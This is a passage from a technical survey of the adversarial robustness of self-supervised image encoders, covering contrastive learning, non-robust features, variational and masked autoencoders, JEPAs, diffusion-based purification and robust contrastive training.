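The ratio is about 310 for a colour image of 224×224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks. It is small only when a few pixels carry nearly all the weight. Limiting the perturbation's ℓ2 norm does not help either, since a perturbation along w shifts the feature about √d times as far as a typical random perturbation of the same length, or 55 times for a 32×32 colour image (d = 3,072).

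Whether a shift matters depends on how much the feature normally varies between images. Suppose pixel values have a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps. A feature with random weights then has a standard deviation of about 64‖w‖₂. Random noise of one step shifts the feature by less than 2% of that, while the worst one-step perturbation shifts it by 69%. At the conventional limit of eight steps, random noise shifts the feature by an eighth of its standard deviation, while the worst perturbation shifts it by 5.5 standard deviations, enough to give almost any image an extreme value of the feature.

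Random sampling is extremely unlikely to find these perturbations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the probability that sign noise shifts the feature by at least kε‖w‖₂ in a chosen direction is at most exp(−k²/2). A quarter of the worst shift corresponds to a k of about 11, which makes the probability at most about 3 in 10²⁷. Trying a million random patterns every second since the Big Bang would have given at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one. Adding random noise to the training images is therefore a poor substitute for training on perturbations found by an attack.

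### What changes in a deep network

An encoder is not linear, but it is approximately linear near a given image x, with f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. Each row of the matrix J acts as w for one coordinate of the representation. If the row spreads its weight over many pixels, the same large ratio applies.

The movement of the whole vector is harder to predict. For ℓ2 perturbations and a representation of m numbers, where m is no greater than d, the worst movement is between √(d/m) and √d times the typical random one. With 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs, this ratio is between 2.4 and 55. It is lowest when J stretches 512 input directions equally and highest when J stretches only one. An encoder with a low ratio could still be fragile if it were sensitive to random noise.

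J also changes from image to image, so the attacker has to compute a new gradient for each one. The linear approximation becomes inaccurate as the perturbation grows, which is why PGD takes many small steps. Unlike in the linear case, no formula gives the largest change in the representation within the perturbation limit.

However, training can reduce the sensitivity that J measures. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) attributes adversarial fragility partly to a representation that is not smooth near the samples, so small input changes cause large output changes. *Adversarially-robust representation learning through spectral regularization of features* proposes a penalty on only the layers up to the representation, because users of self-supervised encoders discard the later layers.

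### Why crops and colour changes do not help much

Ordinary contrastive learning does not necessarily produce this kind of smoothness. It rewards an encoder for giving altered copies of an input the same representation, but the encoder learns this consistency only for the alterations it sees in training. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* conjectures that, because contrastive learning rewards this consistency, it suits adversarial pre-training better than older self-supervised tasks do, but that conjecture is about training that includes an attack.

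Fewer than a dozen numbers determine a typical altered copy of an image, including the position, size and shape of the crop, the changes in brightness, contrast and hue, and the strength of the blur. An attacker can change each of the image's 3,072 pixel values separately. Consistency under the random alterations therefore constrains the encoder along only a few of the directions in which an attacker can change the image.

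Such a constraint can do little to make the linear feature robust. Suppose the feature must stay the same under any uniform shift in red, green or blue. The 1,024 weights for each colour must then add up to zero, which gives three conditions. Subtracting each colour's average weight satisfies them and barely changes the weights, because for random weights that average is only about 1/32 of the size of a typical weight. The corrected feature is invariant to uniform colour shifts, however large, but the worst small perturbation still moves it about 44 times as far as random noise does.

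Blurring imposes more conditions, because a feature unaffected by blur cannot depend on fine speckle, though an attacker can still use smoother patterns. In a deep network, colour distortion may bring some wider benefit, as Çağatan and colleagues' BYOL results hinted, but the loss can be minimised without it.

Good accuracy on ordinary images requires much less of the encoder than robustness does. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) explain in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* how training without labels can still group images by class. Crops of two different cars may be nearly identical if both show little more than a tyre. Training pulls each car's views together, so the tyre crops link the two cars, and chains of similar overlaps can link a whole class. The image alterations, such as cropping, must be strong enough to create these links but not so strong that views of cars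 overlap with views of pens.

A low contrastive loss does not by itself guarantee that a representation separates the classes, because that also depends on the choice of alterations. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the views of each image align perfectly and the representations cover the sphere evenly, yet a classifier does no better than random guessing because the encoder separates individual images without grouping them by class.

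With suitable alterations and some assumptions about the data, the theory bounds a classifier's loss. But the pre-training loss and the classification loss are both averages over randomly altered natural images, and an attacked image is not drawn from that distribution. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) make this point about theoretical guarantees for self-supervised learning in general in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning* that earlier theory had not connected the unsupervised loss to a classifier's loss under attack, and they try to do so.

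### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

One possible reason an encoder becomes sensitive to so many directions is that the sensitivity is useful. For example, two classes of 32×32 color images might differ only in a faint, fixed speckle. In class A, half of the 3,072 values are one brightness step above average and the other half are one step below. Class B has the reverse pattern. In both classes, every value also varies independently by about 20 steps.

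No single pixel is informative, but a classifier that adds up all the evidence gets a signal of 3,072 against noise of about 1,109 and is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who changes each value by two steps turns class A's speckle into class B's, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.3%. Using the speckle was the right choice if the only goal was accuracy on ordinary images.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real image collections contain many patterns of this kind. They define a feature as any function from an image to a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature φ is *useful* if the average of y·φ(x) is above zero, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robustly useful* if this average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the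 worst permitted perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful but loses its correlation with the label under attack, as the speckle does.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset that looks mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a class at random and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose that class. They then gave the image the new label, so a picture that still plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Its accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for random guessing.

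Since the visible content had almost no relation to the labels, the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. The visible content may still have helped slightly, so a stricter version of the experiment replaced the random classes with a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a cat. A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn to call dogs cats and fail on the ordinary test. The network trained on this version still reached 43.7% accuracy on that test.

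The researchers also ran the experiment in the other direction. For each training image, they adjusted a randomly chosen second image until an adversarially trained classifier represented the two alike. This "robust dataset" should contain mostly the patterns that the robust classifier used. A network trained on it in the ordinary way was somewhat robust. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary classifier, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

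These experiments are strong evidence that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. They do not rule out other causes, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features.

### Do self-supervised encoders use the same patterns?

The explanation seems to depend on labels. A classifier learns to use the speckle because the speckle helps predict the class, but a self-supervised encoder isn't trained to predict classes. If non-robust features came only from learning with labels, training without labels might avoid them.

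Li and colleagues tested this by training different kinds of learner on robust and non-robust datasets, which they had made from supervised networks by the same matching procedure. They used a supervised network, SimCLR, a masked autoencoder (which fills in hidden patches) and a diffusion model (which removes added noise). They trained a linear probe on each self-supervised encoder and tested it on ordinary images. For each learner, they divided the accuracy by its accuracy when trained on natural images.

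On CIFAR-10, SimCLR scored 0.791 with the robust dataset and 0.433 with the non-robust one. The lowest score of any learner with the non-robust dataset was 0.307, while random guessing would score a little over 0.1. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust scores were 0.645 for the supervised network and 0.141 for the diffusion model. The paper also reports 0.074 for SimCLR, but this conflicts with its statement that the lowest of the four scores was 0.134.

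Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not "real" features but shortcuts that work for only one kind of learning. The evidence for the difference is good, though the test is somewhat biased against non-robust features. Each image in the non-robust dataset clearly shows one thing but is labelled as another, of which it contains only faint traces. A supervised learner can use the label to find those traces, whereas a self-supervised learner has nothing to mark them as important and will naturally represent the visible picture instead. We would therefore expect low scores from self-supervised learning even if the traces contained real information about the class.

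The more important result for robustness is in the paper's appendix. Li and colleagues attacked each self-supervised learner using its own loss and built a non-robust dataset from each one. For the contrastive encoder, they adjusted random noise until its representation nearly matched that of a chosen photograph, though it still looked like noise to a person. They then trained all four kinds of learner on each dataset and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10.

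| Source of the patterns | Supervised learner | Contrastive learner | Masked learner | Diffusion learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

A contrastive learner reached 60.0% accuracy from patterns that were nearly useless to the other learners, so contrastive learning has non-robust features of its own. The effect is weaker for the diffusion model and barely present for the masked autoencoder, whose patterns worked almost as well for the contrastive learner. An attacker who has the encoder can target whatever patterns it uses, even if a supervised network would have used others.

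The attacks also transferred poorly between objectives. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 4/255, perturbations that raised the full contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Perturbations that moved the representation as far as possible reduced it to 33.2%, and a direct attack on the classifier's loss reduced it to 0.8%. Part of the poor transfer therefore came from the projector and the random alterations in the contrastive loss. This poor transfer gives a defender little protection, because an attacker who knows the classifier can attack it directly.

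Li and colleagues also questioned the robust datasets. A supervised network trained normally on one of them had a robust accuracy of 12.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255, well below the adversarially trained network that had supplied the patterns. With robust data from a supervised source, the weakest of the four learners had a robust accuracy of only 0.23%. Even the supervised results depended heavily on ordinary training choices. Adding random flips and crops raised robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 8.2% to 19.5%. Removing fragile patterns from the data is evidently not enough to make a network robust, because the network can still respond sharply to perturbations that were not useful signals in its training data.

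### Stable features, overlapping classes

*Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2025) comes closer to supporting the hope that contrastive training avoids fragile patterns. Mehlman and Narayanan found that contrastive features were more resistant to adversarial perturbations than supervised ones, but separated the classes less well, which limited how much they could contribute to a classifier's robustness.

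The two findings are compatible because whether a label changes depends on how far the representation moves relative to its distance from the decision boundary. For example, a supervised representation that an attack moves 4 units toward a boundary 5 units away keeps its label, while a contrastive representation moved only 2 units toward a boundary 1 unit away does not. Gupta and colleagues' results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation.

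Comparisons of feature stability also need a common scale. Halving every number in a representation halves how far it moves under any attack, but it also halves every margin, so a classifier rescaled to match gives the same answers. Smaller movement in contrastive features is therefore evidence of robustness only if it is smaller relative to the distances between the features of images that the classifier has to tell apart.

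### Finding stable features with a graph

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, look for stable features directly instead of hoping that robustness will emerge from another objective. They require a feature to barely change when an attacker moves an image by up to ε, and to vary substantially across the dataset. The second requirement rules out collapse, and neither needs labels.

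Their method treats each of n images as a point in a graph and joins two points if the distance between the images is at most a threshold T. It then assigns a number vᵢ to each image by solving

$$\min_v \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{joined}} (v_i-v_j)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i v_i=0,\;\; \sum_i v_i^2=1$$

The sum is small when neighbouring images have similar values, and the constraints force the values to differ across the dataset. The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph's *Laplacian*, a matrix with each point's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 wherever two points are joined. The first eigenvector is not useful because it gives every image the same value. Further eigenvectors supply more features.

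When the data form two well-separated groups, the method gives a feature that separates them and does not change under attack. Suppose that images in the same group are at most 4ε apart, images in different groups are at least 10ε apart, and T is 6ε. An attacker who moves every image by ε can change any distance by at most 2ε. Images in the same group are then still within 6ε of one another, and images in different groups are at least 8ε apart, so the graph does not change. The feature is 1/√n in one group and −1/√n in the other, both before and after the attack.

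For less tidy data, Garg and colleagues prove a bound. Let λ₂ and λ₃ be the second and third smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian, and let the signs + and − mark the graphs with thresholds T + 2ε and T − 2ε. If an attacker moves every image in the dataset X by up to ε to give X′, then, apart from a possible change of sign, the vector F of feature values moves by at most

$$\|F(X)-F(X')\|\le 2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}}$$

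The feature is stable if a small change of threshold hardly affects λ₂ and a wide gap separates λ₂ from λ₃. The bound is informative only when the fraction is below 1/4, because two unit vectors are at most √2 apart when the sign of one can be flipped to bring them closer. The two thresholds account for every permitted perturbation, so the guarantee covers the worst case without sampling perturbations.

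Garg and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If any function of the dataset is stable and varies enough, the spectral feature is also stable, but only against perturbations a sixth as large and with a weaker guarantee. When the graph has few connections per point and a wide gap between eigenvalues, an unstable spectral feature would therefore suggest that the data contain no robust feature. They note that a useful bound would often require an extremely large dataset.

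An encoder must also handle images that were not in the original dataset. For each new image, the method adds it to the graph, finds the second eigenvector again and uses the new image's entry as its feature. Garg and colleagues prove a similar stability result for this procedure, but the procedure takes a lot of computation. The 11,000 handwritten digits in their experiment make about 60 million pairs, and ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would make more than 800 billion.

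On those digits, a linear classifier using 20 spectral features did better than a small adversarially trained network when the perturbations were large enough. The test was weak because the researchers attacked only the neural network and reused the same perturbed images on the spectral features, since computing gradients through the graph took too much computation. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might reduce the method's accuracy. In a separate test on all 45 pairs of digits, the theoretical bound had a correlation of 0.52 with the robustness of adversarially trained networks, after they removed one outlier.

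The method also depends on distances between raw images, and its stable features may not be relevant to a task. For handwritten digits, images that are close in pixel values often show the same digit. But two photographs of the same aeroplane against different skies can be further apart than photographs of an aeroplane and a bird against the same sky. Contrastive learning avoids this dependence by using crops and colour changes, which can link images that are far apart in pixel values, but these links do not guarantee that the representation is stable under an attacker's small perturbations.

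## Do generative and masked-reconstruction objectives do better?

Researchers once hoped that generative models would be harder to attack than contrastive encoders, because a generative model has to account for the whole image, while a contrastive encoder only has to match some images and separate others. A model that had learned what real images look like might give a perturbed image a low probability instead of a confident wrong label.

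Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether generative training gives robustness, using a *Boltzmann machine*. This is a network that assigns an energy to every joint setting of its pixels and hidden units, with lower energy meaning higher probability. Their model inferred the digit class itself, so a failure could not be explained by a weak classifier added on top. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it misclassified 0.88% of clean images and 97.5% of attacked ones. An ordinary classifier misclassified 89.4% of attacked images under the same limit on perturbation size.

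The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness steps. That is eight times the usual limit for photographs, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are almost purely black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model robust, though they left open whether some other form of generative training might help. Their experiment was also not strictly a test of label-free training, because the model must have seen labels to infer digit classes.

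A much simpler model, a radial basis function network, did show the low confidence they had looked for. It responds only to inputs close to a stored template. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, these networks generalise poorly.

### What a variational autoencoder's loss controls

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) needs no labels and contains an explicit encoder, so it suits the question better. Its encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes z, usually a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. A second network, the decoder, turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training minimises

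$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big]\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over the training images. The left term measures reconstruction. With the usual choice of decoder it is, up to constants, the squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. The right term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It keeps the codes near a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard normal distribution, so that codes drawn from the prior decode into plausible images. For one coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

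Neither term compares an image with its neighbours. Suppose the encoder gives an image μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1 in some coordinate, and gives a barely perturbed copy μ = −1.5 and σ = 0.1. The two codes are 30 standard deviations apart, but the divergence is 2.93 for both because it depends only on each code's distance from the prior. The reconstruction term does not penalise the gap either, since the perturbed copy is not in the training set.

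In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) trained a toy VAE whose inputs and codes take only a few discrete values. The loss weights each possible input by how often it occurs in the dataset. An input that never occurs has weight zero, so training leaves its code at its random initial value. The trained model fitted the data fairly well and its decoder was smooth, but its encoder was not. Good reconstructions and realistic samples are therefore poor evidence that an encoder is stable.

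The toy model exaggerates the problem because it has separate parameters for every input. A real network uses the same weights for all inputs, so learning the code of one photograph also affects the codes of nearby ones, although the loss doesn't require those codes to agree.

It is less clear how much the VAE's own randomness helps. A VAE samples its codes with noise, which forces the decoder to give similar outputs for similar codes. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) argues that this noise also smooths the encoder, so that similar images get similar codes, but acknowledges that a standard VAE is still not smooth enough.

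### Attacks on the code

The earliest attacks gave a mixed picture. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make a VAE reconstruct a completely different image from the one it received. Attacking the output directly only blurred it, so they attacked the code. They searched for a distortion d that minimised

$$\Delta\big(z(x+d),\,z(x_{\text{target}})\big)+C\,\|d\|$$

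where Δ is the divergence between the two code distributions and C sets the price of a larger distortion. They repeated this for 25 pairs of images from MNIST and 25 from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 100 values of C for each pair.

Tabacof and colleagues found that autoencoders were much harder to attack than classifiers. Distortions large enough to fool a classifier barely changed the reconstructions, and each further gain for the attacker required a roughly proportional increase in distortion. They had expected a sudden collapse at some point, as happens to a classifier's probabilities. But a classifier's raw scores also changed in proportion to the distortion, and the collapse appeared only in the last step, which converts scores into probabilities.

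Some of this apparent robustness arises because the attacker is trying to replace a whole picture, which is harder than changing a label. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, trained a classifier on the codes of a VAE-GAN, a VAE with an extra network that judges whether its images look real. The classifier was 98.05% accurate on MNIST. A targeted attack reduced its accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen class every time, but many of the same images still did not decode into the chosen digit. Anyone using the encoder in a classifier needs the label to be robust, so robust reconstructions are not enough.

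On SVHN, an attack that matched the latent code of a chosen target made the VAE reconstruct about 85 of 100 images as convincing zeros, compared with about 5 when the attack used the VAE's own loss. Random noise of the same size had no significant effect on MNIST reconstructions. But the attack perturbations were large. On SVHN, their average ℓ2 length was 2.80, more than five times the 128/255 limit common for CIFAR-10 images of the same size, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1. In one set of 12 attacked images, two already looked like the target digit before reconstruction.

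### Penalising the worst nearby code

Cemgil and colleagues' repair adds the missing comparison to the loss. For each training image, PGD searches for the permitted perturbation δ* that moves the code distribution furthest, and training then pulls the two distributions together. Leaving aside an entropy term and a second copy of the penalty on codes far from the prior, the addition is

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,W_2^2\big(q(z|x),\,q(z|x+\delta^*)\big)$$

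Here γ sets the strength of the penalty and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For the normal distributions above, its square is the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the standard deviations. The codes at 1.5 and −1.5, which the ordinary loss did not distinguish, have a squared distance of 9. The decoder never trains on the perturbed image, so the model still learns to generate the original data.

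Cemgil and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE and a smooth encoder on CelebA, a large dataset of face photographs. They froze both encoders, trained linear probes for 17 attributes without adversarial training, and attacked the probes using PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The ordinary VAE's robust accuracy was 0.0% on all 17 tasks. The table shows selected results.

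| Attribute | VAE, clean | Smooth encoder, clean | Smooth encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 97.8% | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| Straight hair | 79.1% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Blond hair | 92.4% | 90.7% | 53.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 95.7% | 33.0% |
| Smiling | 82.7% | 85.7% | 1.1% |
| Gender | 81.1% | 81.6% | 0.7% |
| Lipstick | 79.2% | 80.3% | 0.6% |

The improvement reduced clean accuracy very little, but the highest scores make it look larger than it is. Only about 2% of CelebA faces are labelled "bald", so a classifier that always answered "not bald" would be right about 98% of the time, and no attack could change its answer. About a fifth are labelled "straight hair", and always answering "no" would match the smooth encoder's clean accuracy there too. The smooth encoder has almost no robustness on smiling, gender and lipstick, which divide the faces much more evenly. The penalty did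 stabilise something, since the ordinary VAE scores zero even on "bald", but the 86.5% score greatly overstates the effect.

The strength of the search mattered in both training and testing. In training, choosing the perturbed copy at random instead of by PGD gave only a limited improvement. In testing, a 50-step attack without restarts typically gave much higher robust accuracy than the stronger attack, so an even stronger attack might well have lowered the scores further.

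The perturbations also changed. The one that made the smooth encoder's probe predict a moustache was recognisable as a beard, whereas the successful perturbation for the ordinary VAE had no visible structure. This suggests that the penalty made the encoder less sensitive to meaningless patterns, though the evidence is a handful of examples.

Other researchers have used similar penalties. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) penalizes the worst-case Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two code distributions. It also reduces the weight on the prior term, because too much weight can make the representation less expressive. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) adversarially trains the VAEs that compress images for modern image generators, to try to improve both image quality and robustness.

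### Filling in hidden patches

*Masked image modelling* cuts an image into patches, hides some at random, and trains an encoder and a small prediction network to fill in the hidden ones. MAE ("masked autoencoder") predicts the pixel values of the hidden patches and minimises the squared error. BEiT predicts which entry in a fixed codebook describes each hidden patch. The codebook leaves out much of the fine detail. PeCo does the same with a codebook designed to capture more of the image's meaning.

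Hiding patches does not prepare an encoder for small perturbations, because a mask removes whole patches and leaves the others unchanged, while an attacker changes every patch slightly. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked five vision transformers of the same size after fine-tuning the pre-trained networks on ImageNet with labels.

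| Pre-training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

MAE does worst in every column of attacked results. The order of the others is less reliable, because PeCo is well ahead of BEiT under PGD but slightly behind it under AutoAttack. At one full brightness step, AutoAttack reduces every network to 0.4% accuracy or less, so none of these objectives produces useful robustness. Gupta and colleagues found the supervised transformer well ahead of MoCo v3, whereas here MoCo v3 is ahead, so small differences between training recipes deserve little weight.

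Huang and colleagues attribute MAE's weakness to the image frequencies it relies on. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine texture and noise. Predicting raw pixels rewards an encoder for keeping fine detail, and the usual attacks put much of their perturbation in the high frequencies. When the researchers filtered the medium and high frequencies out of clean images, MAE lost more accuracy than the other networks. Its gradients were also larger at those frequencies.

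Changing the training target gives more direct evidence. A *perceptual loss* compares the reconstruction with the original using another network's internal features instead of pixel by pixel. Adding this loss raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 1.9% to 9.3%, about the same as the supervised network, and raised clean accuracy slightly. Accuracy under AutoAttack was still only 2.3%. So the reconstruction target affects robustness, although a perceptual loss changes more than the balance of frequencies.

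Fine-tuning complicates the explanation because it changed the networks' weights after pre-training. The attack disturbed MAE's last three layers much more than BEiT's or PeCo's. Huang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had altered those layers most, since predicting pixels is further from classification than BEiT's and PeCo's pre-training tasks are. Some of the weakness may therefore come from fine-tuning rather than from masked pre-training.

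### Predicting representations instead of pixels

If pixel targets encourage reliance on fine detail, an obvious alternative is to predict the representation of the hidden part. This is the idea behind *joint-embedding predictive architectures*, or JEPAs. In the notation of *Social-JEPA* (2026), the encoder turns a visible context and a hidden target into representations z_c and z_t, and a predictor p is trained to minimise

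$$\big\|\,p(z_c)-\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\big\|_2^2$$

The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the target as fixed. A JEPA can discard texture that does not help prediction, which might remove some fragile patterns. But its loss, like the VAE's, is an average over natural images.

The loss also doesn't determine distances between representations. *Social-JEPA* points out that a model with zero loss keeps zero loss after any invertible linear change to its representation, provided the predictor changes to match. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 would make the encoder 1,000 times as sensitive in that coordinate without raising the loss. A linear probe could undo the change, but low JEPA loss can't guarantee that a perturbed image's representation stays close to the original's.

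There seems to be no strong result from 2025 or 2026 on how masked or predictive encoders respond to worst-case small perturbations. The closest is *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026), which tests four frozen JEPA encoders on chest X-rays. Attacks and ordinary corruptions together reduced the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed representations to as little as 0.33. The disease detection score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell by up to 0.12.

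Neither attack used gradients. One estimated a harmful direction by trying random changes. The other started with a large change and shrank it for only 80 queries, so the final perturbation may not have been small. The study shows that these encoders are unstable, but not how they compare with other encoders under a full-strength attack at 8/255.

Mansur and colleagues also trained a small network on top of each encoder, using both clean and perturbed images. Similarity at this network's output rose above 0.97 in nearly every case, and the disease score recovered by up to 0.10. The encoders themselves did not change. The similarity is also hard to interpret, because partial collapse would raise it too. Another network, which matched features to a learned codebook and was trained only on clean images, lowered the score on perturbed images, by 0.15 on average for one encoder.

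### Robustness from outside the encoder

The claim that "generative models are robust" often refers to systems in which the encoder plays little or no part. One approach, *analysis by synthesis*, asks how well a generative model of each class can explain an image and chooses the class with the best explanation. Diffusion models made this approach practical for photographs. A *diffusion classifier* adds noise to an image x at many levels, asks the model to remove it on the assumption that the image belongs to class y, and chooses

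$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\;\frac{1}{DT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\|h(x_t,\sigma_t,y)-x\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here h is the model's restored image, x_t is the image with noise of strength σ_t, D is the number of pixel values, and w_t weights each of the T noise levels. To change the prediction, a perturbation must change which class gives the smallest restoration error, averaged over many random noise samples. The method takes a lot of computation because the model must restore the image many times for each class. It also needs a diffusion model conditioned on class labels, so it isn't label-free.

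*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced a diffusion classifier as a defence. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) describes diffusion classifiers as having state-of-the-art robustness in experiments under several threat models, including attacks unlike any used in training. Experimental rankings depend on the strength of the attacks, a weakness that *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (2018) had pointed out in the evidence for earlier defences. The 2024 paper's certified results would not have this weakness, because they rest on proof.

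*Purification* uses a generative model to clean an image before it is passed to an ordinary classifier. Kos and colleagues tried a simple version with their VAE-GAN. They passed attacked images through it once and classified the reconstructions, which improved accuracy by 60% on average against their attacks. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion version, adds enough noise to mask the perturbation and then removes the noise step by step.

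Stronger attacks have cut DiffPure's reported robustness. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, argued that the standard attacks were designed for adversarially trained networks and might not suit purification. Each run of the purifier draws new noise, so the gradient changes each time, and computing it through the whole cleaning process takes a lot of memory and time. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient and averaged it over many runs. Robust accuracy fell to 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original DiffPure paper and 51.13% under Lee and Kim's procedure. More steps or more averaging did not reduce it further.

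A separate attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), reached almost the same figure, lowering the purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 70.64% to 46.88%. That accuracy is still far higher than an undefended network's and close to the AutoAttack result for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model, although the attacks differ. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the earlier gains as overestimated and cites the models' internal randomness as a reason for caution.

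Huang and colleagues' main defence for MAE also works on the input. It adds patterns, chosen with the help of labels, to each image's medium and high frequencies, then combines the predictions for the original and altered images. Accuracy at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 69.3% under PGD, but only from 0.0% to 15.9% under AutoAttack. By default, PGD could not differentiate through the step that chose the pattern. A version with a differentiable choice kept 53.8% under PGD and 14.0% under AutoAttack, so both versions lose most of their apparent robustness under AutoAttack's broader set of attacks.

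Attacking the frozen encoder directly would test whether such a result concerns the representation. DiffPure would not keep its 46% under this test, because the classifier behind the purifier is as fragile as before. The frequency patterns added to MAE's input and the extra networks on top of the JEPA encoders also leave the encoder unchanged, and a diffusion classifier produces no reusable representation. These results concern the inference procedure. The MAE and BEiT comparisons concern encoders, but only after fine-tuning with labels. Cemgil and colleagues' CelebA results are the clearest evidence about a representation learned without labels, and their gains came from including an attack in training, not from reconstruction.

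## How can an encoder be trained against perturbations without labels?

The penalty that stabilised a variational autoencoder's codes on CelebA needed no labels, because PGD searched for the perturbation that moved the code furthest. In contrastive learning, an attacker can instead target the contrastive loss, which is low when the network can tell one image from all the others in the batch. The attacker can raise this loss by making the network mistake the image for a different one. Kim and colleagues call this an *instance-wise attack*, and their method, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), trains an encoder to withstand it.

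### Attacking an image's identity

RoCL adds an attack to SimCLR's training loop. For each image x in a batch:

1. Apply two random alterations to x, which gives the views v and v′.
2. Perturb v, within the size limit ε, to raise the contrastive loss. Call the result u.
3. Compute a loss that treats both v′ and u as positives for v.
4. Update the encoder and the projector to lower that loss.

SimCLR's loss allows only one positive for each view, so Kim and colleagues extend it to a set. Let P be the positives for a view v, let N be its negatives (the views of other images in the batch), and let z be the projector's output for a view. The loss is

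$$L_{\mathrm{con}}(v,P,N)=-\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p\in P}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v,z_p)/\tau}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_v,z_n)/\tau}}$$

As before, sim is cosine similarity and τ is the temperature. The attack is PGD on this loss, with the other view v′ doing the job of the label. It starts from v and repeats

$$v^{s+1}=\Pi\big(v^{s}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{v^{s}}L_{\mathrm{con}}(v^{s},\{v'\},N))\big)$$

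Here s counts the steps, and α and Π are the step size and projection as before, with the limit centred on v.

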